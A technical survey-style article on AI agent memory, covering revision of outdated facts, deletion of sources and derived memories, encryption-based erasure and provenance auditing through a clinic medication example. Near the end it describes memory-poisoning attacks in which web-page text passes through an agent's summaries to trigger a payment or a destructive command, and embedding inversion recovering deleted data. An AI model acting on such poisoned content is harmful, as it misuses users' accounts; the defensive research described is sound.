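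Park also argues that Kumiho satisfies AGM's basic rules for revision but deliberately breaks its Recovery rule, under which removing a belief and then adding it back should restore everything lost in the removal. Suppose one revision contains both the patient's dose and her allergy. Removing the dose takes the whole revision out of use, and adding the dose back does not bring back the allergy. Park defends this on the grounds that the old revision is still in the archive, where an operator can restore it openly.

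In Kumiho, each new revision replaces the whole previous one, so the agent must repeat everything that has not changed. In this example, if the agent writes only the new dose, the allergy disappears from the current profile. Storing one fact per item avoids this problem.

One of Park's proofs also requires each revision to contain only one fact. The proof is meant to establish Relevance, the rule that a system removing belief A may drop belief B only if B helps to imply A. An allergy does not help to imply a dose, but if both are in the same revision, the proof treats that as enough of a connection, which is a weaker condition than Relevance.

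The proof of consistency assumes that two distinct stored statements can't contradict each other. If the agent created a new item for 10 mg instead of revising the existing one, both doses would be current and the proof would still hold. Park leaves the choice of item to the agent. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios, but these test only whether the software follows the rules, not whether agents choose the right item.

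### Zahn and Chana's test of version chains

Zahn and Chana tested whether supersession links let a system answer questions about the past. They created 50 concepts with three versions each and asked about current and earlier values. The system with version chains answered every question about earlier values correctly, and the system that overwrote old values answered none.

This result follows almost entirely from the design, because an overwritten value can no longer be retrieved. Zahn and Chana call it a difference in capability, not a measured improvement. Their method also assumes that the concept each update belongs to is already known, so the test does not show that software can recognise a replacement in ordinary conversation.

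The paper's better-known result, a rise in accuracy from 13.3% to 100%, concerns a filter that controls what enters the store, so it is not evidence for version chains. That experiment used 50 objects, ten correct and 40 misleading, and three random seeds. Zahn and Chana acknowledge that their samples are small.

The filter could even make corrections harder. One of its three signals is novelty, measured by how far a new item's embedding is from those already stored. A corrected dose closely resembles the old one, so it would score low. The experiments gave more weight to the source's reputation than to novelty, which would help a correction from a pharmacy more than one from an unknown sender.

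### False replacements and mistaken merges

A false supersession hides a fact that is still true. A document that arrives late can cause one. If the clinic scans a January letter in July, the newest record contains an old dose. Rasmussen and colleagues say that Graphiti consistently prioritizes the information it received most recently. A store that relied on this rule alone would bring back the old dose, so software should compare valid dates before it replaces a fact.

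An operator can restore the old version because it survives, but deleting the faulty source may not be enough to do so. According to Zep, an invalidated fact stays invalidated after someone deletes an episode. If a message from the wrong patient had invalidated the 20 mg fact, the operator would have to delete the message, restore the fact and check any memories written in the meantime.

Mistaken merges are harder to notice. Graphiti searches for entities with similar names or summaries, uses a model to check whether they are the same, and writes a new name and summary if it finds a match. If it merged two patients called John Smith, one man's 10 mg dose could supersede the other's 20 mg dose, and the history would look like an ordinary change of dose.

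To separate the two men, an operator needs a detail in their original episodes that distinguishes them, such as a patient number. The operator then has to rebuild the facts, the supersession links and the shared summary. A dated record of the merge would show which later changes to check.

### A corrected fact with an uncorrected summary

Correctly superseding one memory can still leave others out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but it makes the stored commute a bad basis for advice.

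STALE is a benchmark of 400 such scenarios with three questions each. One asks directly whether the old information still holds. Another assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day". The last asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week. The May 2026 study tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best one got 55.2% right. Systems often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it.

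Some of the scenarios call for conclusions that are too uncertain to record without checking. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as invalidating the Portland address, but the user could be on holiday. With evidence like this, marking the address as uncertain and asking the user would be safer than superseding it.

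Wang and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, StateChangeBench, to measure which dependent memories a system revises after a change. It has 50 cases, and in 40 of them the change must spread to other memories. The table gives the share of necessary revisions that each system missed and the share of memories it wrongly invalidated. The last column gives an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, for cases where the change had to pass through at least three links.

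| System | Missed | Wrongly invalidated | F1, three or more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 44.1% | 17.2% | 30.8% |
| Zep / Graphiti | 40.8% | 15.6% | 34.6% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 33.8% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' prototype | 29.6% | 10.6% | 49.1% |
| StateGraph | 10.8% | 5.2% | 75.1% |

StateGraph uses a model to judge whether each memory that may depend on an old fact would still hold if that fact failed and all other evidence stayed the same. If the memory would fail, the link is strict. If the memory would become doubtful, or other evidence would still support it, the link is weak. If nothing would change, there is no dependency. StateGraph invalidates a memory only when a strict link fails and no independent support remains. It marks a memory as uncertain when a weak link fails and no other support remains.

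At the clinic, a reminder schedule based on 20 mg would need recalculating. A note that the patient tolerates the drug well might become uncertain, while a note about her preferred pharmacy would stay the same. Links recorded under the sound rule might connect all three to m1, because that rule records everything in the prompt. The links identify memories to check, but treating every linked memory as outdated would discard good ones. When Wang and colleagues made StateGraph invalidate every dependent memory it reached, wrong invalidations rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

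Rewriting the affected memories takes time, and the old text can mislead someone in the meantime. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes a policy that flags dependent topics for revision when a field changes, while the repairs run in the background. The clinic could keep a flagged summary out of answers until the assistant has rewritten it.

StateGraph's lead needs confirmation. Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves, used a single model and did not record how many times they ran each test. The same model proposes the links and checks them, so it can make the same mistake twice. StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5% of the dependencies in the benchmark. On STALE, which another team built, StateGraph scored 52.0% and CUPMem 51.7%.

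## Deleting a source and everything derived from it

Correcting a fact leaves its old text in the store. Deletion has to remove that text, every copy of it, and every memory the system wrote from it, while leaving the rest of the store usable. Bakkali and Merimi call these two requirements forgetting fidelity and coverage retention.

Asking a chatbot to forget something rarely removes it. Ohrimenko gave two OpenAI models ten facts about each of 100 invented people, then asked them to forget one fact per person. Both models had the whole conversation in their prompts. gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% of the questions about the forgotten facts, and gpt-5-nano answered 98.5%. In a similar test with fictional authors, gpt-5-nano's score rose from 89% to 95% after the request. The request may have raised the score by repeating the facts closer to the question. A system should therefore keep deletion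 requests out of its memory.

Deleting every message that resembles the request works better but is hard to tune. In a test on 20 of the people, one similarity threshold left 9% of the deleted facts answerable and lost 14% of the facts the user wanted to keep. Another threshold removed as much as DeLLM, Ohrimenko's own system, but kept only about a quarter of the other facts. DeLLM follows recorded links from a message to every reply generated with that message in the prompt. In the test with 100 people, it cut correct answers about deleted facts to 2.5% and kept the other facts.

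### Deleting the June message step by step

Suppose the patient asks the clinic to delete m2, her message of 10 June. The clinic would:

1. Identify the source record and show the patient what the deletion will affect.
2. Compute the closure by following the derivation graph from m2 to s and p, and to any saved answer that the assistant wrote with one of these in its prompt.
3. Take the whole closure out of use, and set a block so that no process imports m2 again.
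4. Delete m2, then delete or rebuild s, then do the same for p.
5. Clear the remaining copies from search indexes, caches, logs, free database pages and backups.
6. Delete the links, and leave a marker without content to record the deletion.

The patient may write "forget my new dose" without naming a message, so the clinic has to search for the messages she means. Ohrimenko recommends listing every message due for removal, with the reason for each, and asking the user to confirm. OpenClaw's command for forgetting a session has a trial mode that prints the full report and changes nothing.

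Step 3 comes before any rebuilding because the assistant may have to answer questions in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in this order. Without the withdrawal step, repairs took about half as long, but every outdated item stayed in use until the repairs finished.

The method depends on complete links, because one missing link can hide everything derived through it. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair. Dropping 5% left 61.8% in use.

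The clinic deletes the links last because it needs them to find everything else. OpenClaw's purge follows a similar order. It removes lines from its session notes, then memory entries, index rows, short-term recall data and copies in its memory backups, and then the rows that record where each entry came from. Finally, it lists the files that the agent edited directly during the deleted sessions so the operator can review them. The purge doesn't delete the original transcripts, which another part of the software handles, and it misses diary passages that paraphrase a deleted session without quoting it.

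### Delete, rebuild or edit a summary with several sources

The summary s draws on m1, m2 and m3, and the patient has asked the clinic to delete only one of them.

The clinic could delete all of s. This needs no model and cannot leave part of m2 behind in the summary, but it loses what m1 and m3 contributed. OpenClaw deletes any entry with a source in the purge and lists which of the deleted entries also had other sources. The operator can then rerun the dreaming process to regenerate what the remaining sessions support.

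The clinic could instead have the model write a new summary s from m1 and m3. The result might be "20 mg in March, 10 mg by 12 June", without the start date that only m2 gave. The clinic would then write a new p from the new s. This keeps the most information, but it takes model calls and needs the surviving sources in readable form.

Sometimes too little survives a deletion to rebuild the items derived from the deleted source. Zhao and colleagues tried every repair that could run after a deletion, but restored only 24.6% of the candidate items in a test on tool use and 5.5% in a test on long tasks, where most items needed the deleted record as an input. Their items included cached tool outputs and stored procedures, so these rates may not apply to a store of conversation summaries.

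The last option is to give a model the old summary and ask it to edit out whatever came from m2. This can preserve details from sources the clinic no longer holds, and may be the only way to do so. But the model reads the deleted information while it writes, so it might replace "since 1 June" with "since early summer". Under the sound rule, which counts everything in the prompt as a source, the edited summary is still derived from m2. OpenClaw's plan rules out this kind of editing as a design decision, without a test of how often it fails.

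A simpler method works for single facts with several sources. *Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the deleted message from each fact's list of sources and keeps the fact if any source remains. The system takes summaries that cover the affected entities out of the search index until it has rewritten them. If a person or thing in the graph has no sources left but still connects others, the system clears its details and keeps an empty node.

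Stashbird passed the defined checks in all 263 test deletions. The tests fixed in advance which statements expressed the same fact, so they did not measure a model's mistakes in matching them. As with Zep's similar rule, a surviving fact may keep wording from the deleted source. The method is therefore safe for a dose that code copied, but not for text that could retain that wording.

### Copies that ordinary deletion leaves behind

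Vector databases often delete an item only by flagging it, which is called soft deletion. Many use an index called HNSW, a graph that connects each embedding to its nearest neighbours. Removing an embedding would mean reconnecting its neighbours, so the software hides it from results and leaves it on disk.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 texts in the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted texts, but the researchers could still read all of those texts' embeddings from the index file. They then used Vec2Text, a model that turns embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted biographies.

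It recovered half of the patients' surnames and 28% of the diagnoses from 1,000 artificial clinical records, but only 3.4% of the drug names. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on Wikipedia-style text, and reconstruction improved after they trained it on clinical notes. A leftover embedding of s might therefore reveal the patient's identity more readily than her medication.

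The flagged points also affect other people's searches, because the software still passes through them to reach the results. For queries close to a deleted item, 95% of the result lists differed from those returned after a true deletion.

Ordinary databases also leave copies of deleted data. SQLite, a widely used database, marks the space of a deleted row as free but keeps the old bytes until new data overwrites them. Ameur and colleagues ran mem0 on six messages that contained three secrets, then searched for each secret and deleted the three matching memories. No current memory mentioned a secret after that, but all three secrets were still in mem0's history table and in the file behind its vector store. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets were still in the history table after the deletions.

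Rebuilding the index or rewriting the database file clears these leftovers from the live system, but not from last night's backup.

### Keys that follow the derivation graph

An operator who encrypts records can delete them by destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. If each record has its own key, destroying the key to m2 would leave s and p readable. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, solves this by computing each derived memory's key from the keys of its sources.

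The system holds one secret, S, and gives each record a random tag t. A function F turns the secret and a tag into a key. HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, mixes several keys into one and cannot be run backwards. For the clinic, the keys would be:

- key(m1) = F(S, t₁), key(m2) = F(S, t₂) and key(m3) = F(S, t₃)
- key(s) = HKDF(key(m1), key(m2), key(m3), F(S, tₛ))
- key(p) = HKDF(key(s), F(S, tₚ))

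To delete m2, the system replaces S with a new secret that still gives the right key for every tag except t₂. Without key(m2), nobody can compute key(s), and without key(s), nobody can compute key(p). The copies of s and p become unreadable even if the software never finds them, while m1 and m3 stay readable. The term F(S, tₛ) lets the clinic delete the summary without deleting its sources.

Replacing the secret in this way is called puncturing, and it relies on a tree with the original secret at the root. A one-way function computes two new secrets from each secret in the tree, and the bits of a tag show which branch to take at each step. A tree for two-bit tags has four leaves: 00, 01, 10 and 11. To puncture 01, the system discards the root and keeps two secrets, the leaf 00 and the branch that leads to 10 and 11. Nobody can compute 01 from these, because the function cannot be reversed.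 Linera uses 32-bit tags, so each deletion adds at most 32 secrets.

Linera protects embeddings the same way. It stores them in encrypted groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. To delete items, the software first decrypts the affected groups, then punctures the secret and writes new groups without those items. With a million records, one deletion took about 9 milliseconds.

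Ameur and colleagues proved that the method protects deleted content even from an attacker who later obtains every file ever written and the current secret. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who has an earlier version of the secret. If the clinic's backup included the secret from the night before, that copy would unlock everything. To keep the secret out of backups, it can be stored in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own scheme, where a key deleted from SQLite can survive in free pages.

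One scheme encrypts embeddings only when someone deletes them, so copies made before the deletion can still be turned back into text. Linera encrypts each record when it stores it, so a backup never contains the plain text.

### How many secrets survived

Ameur and colleagues tested these methods on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations. After each session, a language model read the session and three retrieved memories, then wrote a summary and a list of facts. The researchers had planted messages containing secrets such as door codes, and deleted all of these messages at the end.

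A simulated attacker then received every file and the current keys. It searched readable records and the files' raw bytes for the exact secret. It also tried to pick out the true sentence from 100 similar ones by comparing embeddings, and checked whether any readable derived memory still mentioned the secret's topic. A secret counts as recovered in the table if any of these methods succeeded.

| Deletion method | 1.5-billion-parameter writer, 5 conversations | 7-billion-parameter writer, 10 conversations |
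|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 70 of 71 |
| One key per record | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| One key for every five sessions | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 3 of 35 | 13 of 71 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 of 35 | 0 of 71 |

Encrypting each record with its own key removed the leftovers in the files but not the model's own copies. The larger model had copied 60 of the 71 secrets exactly into its summaries and facts, so most recoveries with separate keys revealed the secret itself. The other seven were weaker, such as a mention of the topic. Under the attributed rule, which links a memory only to its three closest sources, the larger model leaked 13 topics because the links missed messages it had used.

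### The cost in lost memories

The sound rule also erases memories that contain nothing from the deleted message, if that message was in the model's context when it wrote them. In the smaller test, deleting 35 messages erased 526 records.

Ameur and colleagues found a simple formula for the share of memories lost when sources are deleted. Let f be the number of source messages behind a memory, including those that reached it through older summaries. Suppose users delete each message with probability p, independently of the others. The memory survives only if all f messages do, so its probability of surviving is (1 − p)^f. For f = 4 and p = 1%, this is 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so 3.9% of such memories are lost.

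When the larger model wrote from whole sessions, a memory had 181.5 source messages on average. Putting this average into the formula gives a loss of 84%, but the measured loss was 73.0%. The estimate is too high because memories with few sources mostly survive, so the formula has to be applied to each memory's own f and the results averaged. For example, if half the memories had 4 sources and half had 359, the average would still be 181.5, but the first half would lose 3.9% and the second half 97.3%, for a total loss of about 51%.

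The law predicts a loss of 77.2% when averaged over the actual values of f. The remaining gap may be due to chance, because many memories share sources and the measurement averaged only three random selections of messages.

The loss shrinks if the model writes from less text. In another run, the model extracted facts from four consecutive messages at a time, without reading older memories. The next table compares the two methods for the larger model. The F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, and it covers only questions whose evidence survived the deletion.

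| | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average sources per memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when 1% of messages go | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost when 10% go | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| F1 before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after 1%, then after rebuilding | 13.8, then 27.9 | 30.7, then 31.8 |
| F1 after 10%, then after rebuilding | 2.0, then 27.3 | 26.6, then 31.9 |

Rebuilding restored answer quality in both cases. After a 1% deletion, the model had to re-summarise 169 whole sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, or rewrite 57 short windows. It wrote the new memories only from surviving records, so the guarantee still held.

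Small windows have drawbacks. A model that reads four messages at a time cannot write a summary like s, which compares March with June, so the assistant would have to make that comparison when it answers a question. With small windows, the model also copied more secrets exactly, 68 of 71 instead of 60, so they would make leaks slightly worse unless keys follow the derivation graph.

Existing software may need changes before it can use the method efficiently. In the run with 60 messages, deletion with Linera left only 3 of 130 memories, because mem0 includes the last ten messages in its prompts. Ohrimenko describes the same problem in chat histories. If every prompt includes the previous exchange, each reply depends on the one before, so deleting one message means deleting everything after it. DeLLM instead shows the model at most five relevant messages.

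### Erasing from a history that nobody may change

An audit history is trustworthy because nobody can alter its entries, but an erasure request requires someone to remove them. Hiding an entry from search does not resolve this conflict. Kumiho's archived revisions, for example, do not appear in normal search but can still be read. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, which makes a memory harder to retrieve, from deletion, which changes what remains stored.

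Encryption lets an operator largely meet both demands. The log keeps every encrypted entry as the system wrote it, and destroying a key makes the content unreadable. Linera's guarantee does not require deleting any rows. However, the derivation graph remains visible, so an observer can still see that a record existed, when the system created it, how large it was and how many memories came from it.

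Erasing m2 also means deleting the date of the dose change, 1 June, from both the 20 mg row and the 10 mg row in the clinic's history, because m2 was its only source. The pharmacy record still shows a dose of 10 mg by 12 June. An auditor can still use the store to explain the 5 June reminder, because the 20 mg dose on file that day came from m1. But the store no longer shows what it held on 11 June, when m2 was its only source for the new dose.

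Deletion must not restore the old dose either. Without the pharmacy record, removing m2 and its supersession link would leave 20 mg as the latest dose on file, even though the patient asked the clinic to erase the message and never said it was wrong. A note that the 20 mg dose is no longer confirmed would prevent a dangerous answer, but it would also reveal that something had changed.

Such markers should hold as little as possible. When OpenClaw forgets a session, it keeps the session and agent identifiers, the reason "forgotten" and the time. These fields contain none of the conversation, but if another table connects the identifier to a patient, the marker shows that the patient had a conversation that someone later erased. Random identifiers help only if the operator also deletes the table that connects them to people.

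Proofs of deletion have the same problem. Chakraborttii and colleagues' scheme produces a signed record that includes a hash (a kind of fingerprint) computed from the user's identifier, two key numbers and the time. Anyone who knows the other values can try a list of user identifiers until one matches, so the hash does not make the user anonymous. The operator signs the record, so the signature shows that the operator reported a key change, but not that every copy of the old key is gone.

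### Stopping deleted data from coming back

A deleted message can return when software rereads an old transcript, rebuilds an index or restores a backup. OpenClaw keeps its markers partly to prevent this. A purge erases the record that the deleted sessions were already processed, so without markers the software would treat them as new. The dreaming process, the import of old sessions and the indexing of transcripts all check the markers and skip the deleted sessions.

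The block covers only these routes and one agent's store. According to OpenClaw, a later conversation, a direct file edit or another memory plugin can reintroduce the same information. OpenClaw also says its markers do not establish physical or cryptographic erasure.

A backup from before the deletion contains the message but not the marker, so the clinic should keep its list of deletions separately and apply it again after every restore. With Linera, a restored copy of m2 stays unreadable as long as the clinic keeps using the current secret.

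### What the remaining records still reveal

Deleting a message and everything derived from it does not delete a fact that other records imply. Suppose the clinic erased m2 and m3 but kept a question from the patient about cutting her tablets in half and a note that her March prescription was lasting twice as long as expected. Neither record contains the new dose, but someone who read both, along with m1, could work it out.

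*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 456 secrets in long artificial conversations. For each secret, the benchmark marks the messages that state it and every minimal combination of other messages that implies it. A deletion succeeds only if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one message from each combination.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. Deleting the messages that stated a secret, together with everything derived from them, made the assistants appear to forget it. In a store that retrieves single messages, the share of correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the researchers gave the same models all the surviving evidence directly, the models recovered 85–99% of the secrets across the five designs. The information was still in the store, but the assistants' searches had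 often missed it.

Zhang and colleagues then let a model delete ten more messages, chosen from twenty that a search had found. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, even though deleting five well-chosen messages would have made any one of them unrecoverable. Choosing the ten from a wider set of search results helped more than deleting all twenty original candidates, which suggests that the search was missing the evidence.

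These rates are probably higher than for most real secrets, because the researchers planted about sixteen combinations of evidence for each one. Still, the clinic has to find out whether the patient wants it to erase a message or to forget a fact. The derivation graph is enough to erase the message, but to forget the fact, someone also has to search for records that reveal it without being derived from the message.

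## Tracing an answer back to its sources

On 5 July a nurse asks the clinic's assistant for the patient's dose, and it answers 10 mg. If the nurse asks why, an auditor can follow recorded links to find the stored records that may have led to the answer. The auditor then needs an experiment to show which records caused it, because a record can be in the prompt without affecting the answer.

An agent's actions need the same audit as its answers. Ding and colleagues argue that any commitment an agent makes outside its own memory, such as a calendar reminder or a half-finished purchase, must stay traceable to the stored record that authorised it.

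### From the answer back to the messages

If the knowledge came from an external memory, the auditor works backwards:

1. Find the request in the log, with the exact prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. List the records that retrieval put into the prompt, in the versions the store held at the time.
3. Follow the derivation graph from each of these records to its source records.
4. Test which records the answer depended on.

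Suppose the log for 5 July shows that the prompt contained the profile entry p, the pharmacy record m3 and a note about parking. Tracing p back through the summary s leads to m1, m2 and m3, so the possible sources of the answer are these three records and the message behind the parking note. If the answer came from a cache, the auditor has to find the earlier request that produced it, because the software retrieved nothing for the nurse's question.

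This list is usually too long, because many of the records on it may not have contributed to the answer. *MemShift* found the same problem with withdrawn consent. To withdraw a source from derived items, an operator needs to know what the items depended on, and a log of what the system read only approximates that.

### Why a citation is not proof

Many assistants cite a source beside each claim. But the model writes the citation the same way it writes the rest of the answer, and *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such citations can be unfaithful. The clinic's model may have learned from drug leaflets that 10 mg is the usual dose, answered from its weights, and cited p because p agreed. Both the answer and the citation would look correct, but the assistant might have given the same answer if the file had said 5 mg.

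To check whether a record affected an answer, the auditor removes only that record from the logged prompt and runs the prompt again with the same model and settings. If the answer changes, the record affected it. Because model output is partly random, the auditor should compare several runs with the record and several without it.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The clinic's test might go like this:

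| Dose records left in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| p and m3 | 10 mg |
| m3 only | 10 mg |
| p only | 10 mg |
| Neither | No dose on file |

The last row shows that the answer came from the records and that either one was enough. A provenance polynomial represents such alternatives as a sum. Removing only one record at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If the model had still answered 10 mg in the last row, the likely source would be its weights. Ten records have 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice an auditor would remove each record alone and then remove together those that contain the same information.

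Changing a record can be more informative than removing it. If the auditor changes the dose in p and m3 to an unusual value, such as 13 mg, and the answer becomes 13 mg, the model was reading the records.

The auditor must also decide where to remove the record from. Taking p out of a fixed prompt tests whether the model used that text. Deleting m2 from a copy of the store, rebuilding s and p, and searching again tests whether the system would have given the same answer without the patient's message. The two tests can give different results, since a new search may return another record in place of the deleted one.

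Running these tests on every answer would take a lot of computation. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier method that compares the model's word probabilities with and without the context, then removes documents one by one. This method requires access to the model's internals and tens of extra runs per answer.

### Shares of a sentence in LMLineage

LMLineage, the system Hou and colleagues built, avoids the extra runs by comparing texts. It runs beside an agent and assigns each sentence of the agent's output to one of the inputs, such as the user's prompt, a web page, a tool result or a stored memory. It first finds the stretch of words in each input document that best matches the sentence. It then compares the embedding of each stretch with that of the sentence and picks the document whose stretch is closest.

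The similarity score becomes that document's share of the sentence, and the system attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. When the agent reuses a sentence in a later turn, the sentence keeps its shares, so an operator can trace a claim back through several turns.

These shares measure how closely the answer resembles the stored records, not what caused it. The model's share is the remainder after the similarity score, so a loose paraphrase of a record would seem to come partly from the model's own knowledge. If the model answered from its weights and a record happened to match, the score would attribute the answer to the record.

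In tests on answers from three models, LMLineage identified the right type of source (user's prompt, web page or model) for 66% to 79% of sentences. The test set had only ten questions, in Chinese, and a language model helped to label it. The shares were also a poor guide to which source was right, differing from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. They were a better guide to whether a sentence came from the input or the model's own knowledge, with a gap of about 18 points.

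Accuracy fell to between 41% and 57% when the software compared each output sentence with every input sentence. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only two or three, so a sentence from the web page often scores highest by chance.

Hou and colleagues also demonstrate incident tracing. After an agent ran a destructive command, one click on the offending sentence led to the poisoned web page passage that had introduced it. They give no figures for how often this works. An investigator could use LMLineage to find a suspect passage quickly, then remove it and rerun the agent to confirm the cause.

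### Listing everything a false record touched

Suppose the pharmacy calls in August to say that m3 belongs to another patient. The auditor now has to trace forwards from m3 to everything it affected. The closure of m3 contains s and p, but m3 also affected the reply to the nurse and a refill order that the assistant sent in July. The auditor can find these in the graph only if the system recorded answers and actions as well as memories.

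Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, build such a graph from an agent's own records. It covers each memory the agent read, each claim and plan it made, each tool it used with the result, each answer and each change to memory. For the clinic, their method would work as follows:

1. Start from m3, or from the step that wrote it if the agent wrote it.
2. Follow the recorded links forwards and collect everything they reach. A step that merely happened later doesn't count.
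3. Keep any item that also has support from an unaffected source. The 10 mg dose would stay because m2 supports it.
4. Delete m3, quarantine unsupported memories that still contain its details, and mark unsupported claims and plans as invalid.
5. Rerun only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The third step is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an item, even if that source supports only part of it. If the refill plan took the dose from m2 and the tablet brand from m3, the method would keep the whole plan. An auditor should therefore save the full list from step 2 before removing anything from it.

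Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They specified which memories were faulty, so the test did not cover finding them. The method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. When the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the method's corrected answers were wrong again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning nearly every step cut this share to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

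The language model was also much better at identifying which claims the fault had affected, with an F1 score of 0.946 against 0.566. For an audit, identifying those claims matters more than repairing the answer. The graph is good for collecting candidates, but a person or another model should judge each one. Another baseline, similar to the remove-and-ask-again test, scored memories by how the outcome would change without them. It removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories.

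The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 that the faults might have affected had other support, and the method quarantined none of the 143. The method also can't reverse what an agent has done outside its own records, so the clinic would have to phone the pharmacy about the refill order.

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) likewise treats a link from a changed fact only as a reason to review a decision. A shorter list may even be enough when a fact is outdated. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. In their controlled tests, these links led to 95% to 100% of the outdated memories but only about half of all the derived memories further down the graph. But that result concerns changed facts, and an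 attacker may deliberately hide the connection.

### Poison that passes through a summary

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) studies attacks in which an attacker puts text on a web page, an agent reads the page, and the agent saves a model's summary of it under its own name. Weeks later, an unrelated question might bring up the summary and trigger a payment. A digital signature on the summary would be valid, because the agent did write it, but would not show that the content came from the web page.

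MemLineage, which is unrelated to LMLineage, signs every memory and also records what the agent had in its prompt when it wrote it. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the text. Each memory has a label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside), and a new memory takes its label from its parents:

label(c) = the highest label among parents of c whose link weight is above τ

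The operator chooses the threshold τ. If every link from the web page to the payment is above τ, distrust of the page passes through every summary in between, and the software can block the payment. An auditor can follow the same links back to the page.

The result depends on the weights. In one simulation, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth link had a weight of 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss it. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a chain of five steps needs a threshold of 0.10 or lower. If no link is above the threshold, the software labels the memory as trusted, which is risky when an attacker may be trying to lower the weights. Giving everything in the prompt a weight of 1, as the sound rule does in effect, avoids this problem but labels more harmless memories as untrusted.

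In a scripted test with three types of attack, signatures alone stopped one type and MemLineage stopped all three. In six banking tasks with a live model deliberately left vulnerable, every attack succeeded against signatures alone and none against MemLineage.

An attacker who can edit the links could also hide a poisoned source from the auditor. MemLineage includes each memory's list of parents in its signature. In Linera, by Ameur and colleagues, decryption fails if anyone changes a record's list of parents. When an operator deletes a memory, MemLineage adds a marker to a permanent log and keeps the original log entry, so the auditor can still prove that the memory existed.

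### When the answer came from the weights

If the model still answers 10 mg after the auditor removes every dose record, the auditor has to look at its training data, but no log connects an answer to the training examples behind it.

The easiest approach is to search the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's training text that match parts of its answer word for word. A match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents. The search can also miss a source, because a model can learn a fact from a document and state it in different words. Training-data attribution instead tries to find which training data caused the answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes causal influence from similar wording.

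The equivalent of removing a record and asking again would be to retrain the model without one example. This costs too much to do for every example, so researchers estimate the result. The classic estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. For a training example z and an answer q, it is:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

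L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The parts of the formula do the following:

- ∇L(z), the training gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss on z fastest. Training on z pushes the weights the opposite way.
- H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, turns that push into a movement. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The weights move little in directions where the rest of the data holds them firmly, and further in others.
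- ∇L(q), the test gradient, turns the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the answer.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. A negative result means that giving z more weight would make the answer more likely, so z supported it.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave out the minus sign because they measure how much the loss falls.

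Suppose a model is a single number fitted to 100 readings, of which 99 are 10 and one is 20. If the loss is half the squared error, the best fit is the average, 10.1, and H is 1. How much the reading of 20 helps the model predict a value of 12 depends on two gradients, 10.1 − 20 = −9.9 for the reading and 10.1 − 12 = −1.9 for the prediction. The influence is −(−1.9)(−9.9) = −18.8. Dividing by the 100 readings and reversing the sign gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.188 if the reading is removed. Refitting without it gives an average of 10 and an actual rise of 0.195.

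### What deep networks break

The formula works well in this example because the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the fit reached that point. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC* that deep networks have no such simple formula. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and training often stops before reaching the bottom of one, so the curvature at the final weights doesn't determine where training on different data would have ended.

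The Hessian is also too large to compute. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 4 billion weights it would have 16 billion billion entries. EK-FAC, a widely used method, approximates it one layer at a time.

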